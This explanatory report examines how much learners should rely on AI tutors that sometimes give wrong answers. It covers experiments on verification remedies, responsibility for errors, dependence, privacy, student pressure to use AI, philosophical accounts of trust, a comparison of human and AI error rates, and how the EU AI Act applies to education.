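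Learners also have to want to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot's answers even when they had fact-checking tools. Some people always checked and others never did, and their own characteristics explained whether they checked. A warmer tone led people to agree with more of the chatbot's wrong answers, so developers could help by making tutors less friendly. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though this may be because careful people are more likely both to consult other sources and to answer correctly.

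Paying people for correct answers helps a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, but people who worked without AI reached 27%. It also raised the share willing to admit they didn't know from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% without AI. A learner's ordinary incentives, such as an exam next month, are probably weaker than immediate payment.

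### Wrong answers stopped, right answers lost

In the experiments that measured both outcomes, the AI was wrong about half the time. Real AI tutors are right much more often, so a learner who becomes more suspicious has many more chances to reject a right answer than to catch a wrong one. The table shows how accurate a tutor can be before each remedy causes more misjudgements than it prevents, assuming the remedy changes learners' judgements as much with other tutors as it did in these experiments.

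| Remedy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Fewer misjudgements overall if the tutor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to verify | Down 12 points | Down 5 points | At any accuracy |
| Answer withheld | Down 19 points | Up 8 points | Less than 70% of the time |
| Doubtful words highlighted | Down 18 points | Up 14 points | Less than 56% of the time |
| Short text about ChatGPT | Down 7 points | Up 18 points | Less than 29% of the time |

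For example, with a tutor that is right 95% of the time, highlighting would stop learners from accepting about 1 wrong answer in every 100 answers and cause them to reject about 13 more right ones. This calculation is only a rough guide, because several of the changes could be due to chance. The first three rows also count only advice that contradicted a person's own answer, and people would probably behave differently with a tutor that was usually right. The reminder's advantage comes from two logic questions per person, and it disappeared on the jars.

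The other remedies are harder to judge. Shorter replies helped learners find logical errors, but Steyvers and colleagues found that people were less confident in brief answers, so learners may also reject a few more right ones. A tutor that always expresses uncertainty gives the same signal with right and wrong answers, and the mixed results for learning are consistent with learners losing some good help along with the bad. Grounding can reduce the wrong answers learners see without requiring them to be more suspicious, but they lose right answers whenever the tutor declines a question it could have answered.

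A learner who rejects a right answer but then looks it up loses only time. A trainee pharmacist learning doses should accept that delay. Someone who wants to understand how a pension works before meeting an adviser could reasonably skip most checks and ask the adviser instead.

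## Ethical concerns about relying on AI tutors

Most remedies for wrong answers leave part of the work to the learner, who has to act on a warning, open a source or finish a calculation. Experiments can only partly answer whether this is fair. Critics also object that AI tutors make learners dependent, collect their data and come with misleading promises.

### Who answers for a wrong lesson

ChatGPT's warning to check important information makes the learner responsible for checking. This is arguably reasonable, because the learner is an adult who knows that the tool makes mistakes, and only the learner knows what the answer is for. A developer cannot tell whether a question about overtime pay comes from a curious reader or from a clerk about to run the payroll.

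The objection to telling learners to check AI's answers is that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. The position paper *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) quotes a high-school pupil from an earlier study: "I don't have the time or skills to verify what AI says". A participant in the same study with doctoral-level education said they always evaluated AI's answers critically. The instruction is therefore easiest to follow for the people who need it least. Beginners may not know which information is important, and a trainee who has never heard that a rule has exceptions won't think to check for one.

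The planted-error experiment in statistics supports this objection, since learners reported few of the errors even with a textbook to hand. But beginners can check some things, such as whether a linked article exists and contains the figure the tutor gave. It seems reasonable to ask them to do that and to leave finding faulty methods and misexplained concepts to people who know the subject.

The provider and the institution share responsibility for an AI tutor's wrong answers, and each can blame the other. When a Coursera learner reported an impossible exercise, support staff replied that the content was Microsoft's responsibility. A provider can change the model, but a university or employer knows the course and can test the tutor on typical questions before anyone depends on its answers. An institution that tells students to use a particular tutor therefore bears more responsibility for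 its mistakes than one whose students choose ChatGPT themselves.

### Errors that fall on those who know least

In the same experiment, the AI's errors lowered marks more for people who knew less statistics. Favero and colleagues argue that learners with weak digital skills are also more exposed to misinformation, so AI could widen existing gaps in education.

Money may further widen the gaps between learners. Wonkhe, a UK higher education policy site, surveyed 1,055 students and held focus groups in February and March 2026 for *Trained to stop learning*. One postgraduate could not afford about £30 a month for a paid AI tool and combined the answers of several free ones. Wonkhe concludes that students who pay get fewer hallucinations, but it did not test the tools. Companies do often reserve their best models for subscribers, though the postgraduate's workaround may also catch some errors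 that a subscriber with a single tool would miss.

The best reply is that many of these learners would otherwise have no tutor. Wonkhe's students give several examples:

- A psychology student who had not studied maths since school used ChatGPT to explain the output of statistics software, because the lectures assumed that everyone understood it.
- A humanities student had to write an essay for a module that strikes had left without teaching, while working to pay the rent.
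- A children's nursing student practised dose calculations with AI before a first hospital placement, because the course had spent too little time on them.

Students with dyslexia or ADHD also told the focus groups that, in most cases, AI helped them more than their universities' formal support did.

This reply is a good defence of learners who use a flawed tutor when they have nothing better, but a weaker one of a university that offers a chatbot where it could have offered teaching. Wonkhe argues that much of students' AI use would disappear if universities fixed unclear assignments, late feedback and missing preparation. The nursing example also shows the danger of relying too much on this reply, since practice made the student feel less likely to make a critical error, but practising a wrong method could have produced the same confidence.

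Trials could settle the factual part of this concern by comparing beginners who have an imperfect AI tutor with beginners who have only the help they would otherwise get.

### Dependence and independent judgement

Favero and colleagues draw on research showing that people remember more when learning is difficult but often mistake the difficulty for failure. In one experiment they cite, students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. A chatbot offers a fluent answer just when the work becomes uncomfortable. Learners who accept it get less practice, lose confidence in their own ability and turn to the chatbot sooner next time.

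Some evidence suggests that students' performance tends to fall when they lose access to AI help. In a study by Gerlich, people who relied more on AI scored lower on a critical thinking test. The study found a correlation, so people who struggle with critical thinking may use AI more.

"Enslave" is a strong word for this evidence, and the paper also cites a study with the opposite result. Students with an AI tutor designed on sound teaching principles learned more than twice as much as students in an active-learning class, and in less time. Favero and colleagues conclude that the risks come from how people use AI, not from the tools. This understates developers' responsibility, because a tutor that gives complete answers by default makes it much easier to take the answer than to use the tutor in other ways.

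Students share the worry, with 59% in Wonkhe's survey fearing that AI could reduce their critical thinking. In the same survey, 38% admitted sometimes submitting work that they could not fully explain without going back to their sources. A doctoral student in art and design struggled to remember her own topic before a presentation and realised that she "had depended on GPT to know for me". However, Wonkhe found that AI use was not among the strongest predictors of the gap between submitting work and understanding it, and that assessment design mattered more.

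Other students said AI had helped them understand. A maths student said it had pointed out a missing instruction in code for drawing a graph, and added, "I remember now." An aerospace engineering student told ChatGPT to ask questions without giving the solutions, and then felt able to contribute to a team project. A student with dyslexia found ideas easier to recall when AI rephrased them.

Adults in online education have reported similar benefits. *Empowering Adult Learners with AI* (Lin, 2026) summarises a study by Lin and Schmidt in which learners interviewed ChatGPT in roles from their own professions and used it for feedback on assignments. The activities encouraged them to reflect, but some learners found ChatGPT's imitation of a person unsettling and were unsure how far to trust its answers.

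These accounts show that AI tutoring does not have to replace thinking. They cannot show how much anyone learned, because people often misjudge their own learning, as the Turkish pupils who used plain ChatGPT did.

Measuring how much people use AI will not settle the dispute either. Wonkhe sorted its respondents into four groups by their answers, and two of the groups used AI at identical rates. In one, 71% were very confident that they understood the work they submitted, compared with 15% in the other. The sorting probably exaggerates this gap, but the equal rates of use are still striking.

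Wonkhe argues that students use AI to learn when they expect to have to show their understanding later. One biomedical science student would argue with the AI and ask it for quizzes before an exam, but for coursework wanted it "to help me get the thing finished". Wonkhe also compares a careful maths student who had an exam with a computing student who had none and worked on "autopilot". It calls the exam the only difference between them, but they also studied different subjects, so the comparison proves little. A better study would give students the same tutor, tell a random half to expect a conversation about their work, and then test everyone without AI.

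### What providers say about trust

Ginny Ziegler (2026) is chief marketing officer of Pearson, an education publisher that sells AI tutors. In *The power of "And"*, she argues that people come to trust AI through results, such as a tutor that helps them understand a difficult concept, and not through policy documents. She reports that students who use AI tutors are four times as likely to be engaged, and that 20% of their questions show higher-order critical thinking.

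Neither figure measures whether the tutors' answers are right. Ziegler does not say which group the students were four times as engaged as, or what share of students' questions showed critical thinking without AI. Ziegler also gives no error rate and does not warn that the tutors can make mistakes.

ChatGPT's warning gives the opposite advice, which is to check its answers. A learner who believes both messages has been promised benefits and told to be careful, but has no number for deciding how much to check. Ziegler's advice to judge by experience doesn't solve this, because learners count the errors they miss as right answers.

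Providers of AI tutors can publish an error rate along with their definition of an error, without which the rate means little. They could fairly point out that no textbook publisher prints an error rate on the cover. The LearnLM Team listed every factual error that its tutors found, so readers could judge the 0.1% error rate for themselves. Some company leaders are also open about their products' limits, as Sal Khan was in his account of Khanmigo.

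A disclaimer is honest, but the trial with medical students suggested that it may do little for the learner. Providers who rely on a disclaimer could test whether it helps their own users catch errors, and publish the result.

### Privacy

Some learners like AI tutors because they can ask a basic question without a colleague or classmate finding out, but a company or university may keep a record of the question. Favero and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of about 4,000 university students in 16 countries in which 61% worried about data privacy. They argue that people who know that someone may store and analyse everything they type will be less willing to make mistakes, which are a normal part of learning. They add that students usually have little say over what their university collects, and that data protection law is often hard to enforce.

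Learners may care more about who sees their ignorance than about whether a record of it exists. A nurse may reasonably prefer to reveal a gap in their knowledge to a distant company rather than to the manager who writes their appraisal. Researchers could test this by telling some learners that a teacher will read their chats and then counting the questions they ask.

Stronger privacy can also make errors harder to correct. In the Munich statistics course, researchers found GPT-4's mistakes by reading its comments. Staff who are not allowed to read a tutor's conversations cannot tell learners which explanations were wrong. They could review the tutor's replies without students' names, but it would then be harder to contact those who received an error. Before learners type anything personal, they should know whether staff can read their conversations and whether their names are attached.

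### Pressure to use a distrusted tool

Oregon State University surveyed its online students in 2024 and 2025. According to the Ecampus report *Online Student and Faculty Perceptions of Generative AI*, most disagreed that information from generative AI was trustworthy, reliable, up to date or accurate. Most also agreed that knowing how to use it would help them get a job and advance in their careers. One student wrote that AI was "literally making me dumber" but made some tasks much easier.

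People in this position do not have an entirely free choice. In Wonkhe's survey, 46% of students worried that not using AI put or would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Among those who worried about this and still did not use AI, 74% were women. Wonkhe also reports a classmate's second-hand account of a hard-working international student who avoided AI, got a lower second-class grade, and then felt "forced" to use it. The student's grades improved, but they were no longer certain they had learned anything.

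Students who refuse to use AI can still encounter its errors. An Oregon State student described classmates who used AI for all their discussion board posts, which were "often inaccurate to the course concepts". Some of Wonkhe's students said their tutors wrote feedback with AI. These students had not chosen to rely on AI and might not know when they were relying on it.

Universities and employers can reply that they require plenty of tools that people dislike. One of Wonkhe's students compared AI to Excel and thought courses should teach it. The comparison works for learning to operate the tool, but less well when a course uses a chatbot as its source of explanations, because students must then depend on answers they have good reason to doubt.

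Oregon State suggests assignments in which students look for strengths and weaknesses in AI output. These would let sceptical students learn to use the tool without having to trust it. An alternative for students who refuse to use AI at all would remove more of the pressure, but it would take staff time, and employers might still expect them to have the skill.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

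Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. People who rely on a shelf are disappointed if it falls, but people who trust a friend with a secret feel betrayed if the friend tells it. The philosopher Annette Baier, who made this distinction influential in the 1980s, held that trust depends on the other party's goodwill. If a language model has no goodwill, learners can rely on it but are mistaken if they think they can trust it.

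C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, argues that trust can also be an unquestioning attitude. A climber trusts a rope when they stop wondering whether it will hold. In this sense, people can trust objects, and a student who has stopped questioning a chatbot trusts it.

No experiment can settle which meaning of trust is right. Most studies of AI tutors avoid the dispute by examining something both philosophers could accept, a willingness to depend on answers that may be wrong. But the dispute has a practical side. Favero and colleagues worry that a chatbot's conversational, authoritative tone leads students to accept what it tells them, and they recommend teaching students that it is an algorithm trained on data, not a conscious being. Experiments can test that advice, and one has already tested the effect of a warmer tone.

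A human tutor who bluffs wrongs the student and can lose their reputation or job. A chatbot has nothing comparable to lose, but the people who build, choose and test it do, and even on Baier's view a learner can trust those people.

### Human tutors and textbooks also make mistakes

Defenders of AI tutors often rightly point out that teachers and textbooks are sometimes wrong too. Wonkhe's students described a blank feedback box, feedback that arrived after they had started the next assignment, and a brief, a marking guide and a template with different requirements. AI drafts could also be better than teachers' replies in the programming course that Van Mullem and colleagues studied.

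But these examples don't provide a human error rate to compare with the AI rates. A fair comparison would give tutors and an AI the same questions, and have graders apply the same definition of an error without knowing the source of each answer. It would also need to measure what happens after an error. A lecturer who makes a mistake may correct it the following week. A publisher can print a correction that applies to every copy of a textbook. A chatbot writes a new explanation for each person, so a correction may never reach the people who read the wrong one.

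Availability also matters, because learners are worse off when their questions go unanswered. In a hypothetical example, learners have 1,000 questions. The human tutor has time for 400 and gets 4% wrong, while the AI tutor answers all of them and gets 3% wrong. Learners notice 30% of the errors in both cases. Someone later corrects half of the human tutor's remaining errors, but only a tenth of the AI's.

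| | Human tutor | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 400 | 1,000 |
| Right answers | 384 | 970 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 30 |
| Wrong answers that learners miss | 11 | 21 |
| Wrong answers that nobody ever corrects | 6 | 19 |

The AI tutor is more accurate and gives 586 more right answers, but a larger share of its answers leave a lasting error (1.9% against 1.4%). The extra right answers are probably worth 13 more lasting errors for someone learning basic economics, but they might not be for a nurse learning doses. The real figures could be very different. The most useful one to measure is how often somebody later corrects an error, because studies of AI tutors so far contain almost no information on it.

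The comparison should also be with the help a learner could actually get. A university deciding whether to replace its tutors should compare the AI with those tutors, while a worker who studies at midnight should compare it with a textbook and a search engine.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It names several education uses as high-risk, which means that providers must meet extra requirements, including on accuracy and human oversight. As the European Commission's *Recital 56* sets out, they are systems that:

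- decide on admission or assign people to institutions or programmes
- evaluate what people have learned
- assess what level of education is appropriate for someone, where this materially influences the education they get
- monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests

An AI tutor can therefore be high-risk in one role and not in another. The table uses examples from the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page.

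| What the AI does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Marks tests or assignments that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Writes progress reports that teachers use when deciding grades | Yes |
| Recommends to teachers whether a new student belongs in a beginner or advanced class | Yes |
| Corrects the mistakes of someone who has chosen to use a language app that leads to no certificate | No |
| Gives feedback on pronunciation that teachers do not use for grading | No |
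| Adapts materials for a student with dyslexia without grading or assessing them | No |

The examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May and open to public comment until 23 July. They leave unclear whether some tutors are high-risk. The Act's wording, as quoted in a conference presentation by Limante (2026), covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning. A university AI tutor that tests students and then decides what each one studies next might therefore be high-risk even if it never gives a grade.

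Marketing can also affect how the law treats a general chatbot. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the Commission's draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk if its instructions, documentation and advertising do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Human oversight alone does not change this, so a company that advertises its chatbot for marking exams could not avoid the rules by telling teachers to check the marks.

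The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk education systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The amendments have been in force since 27 July, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

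| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in areas such as education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The EU bans AI emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The ban would probably rule out a university tutor that watched students' faces for signs of boredom.

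The high-risk rules concern decisions about people more than the quality of explanations. A chatbot that only explains compound interest is not high-risk under them, even if its explanation is wrong. If a learner loses money because of the error, responsibility depends on other areas of law, such as contract and negligence, which differ between countries.

The July amendments also softened the Act's duty to teach people about AI. Organisations that provide or use AI systems originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They must now take measures to support that understanding among staff and others who use AI on their behalf. An employer who gives payroll clerks a training chatbot must therefore do something to help them use it. The duty does not clearly cover university students, who use a tutor for their own benefit. An adult who studies alone with ChatGPT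 has no employer or university to provide training.
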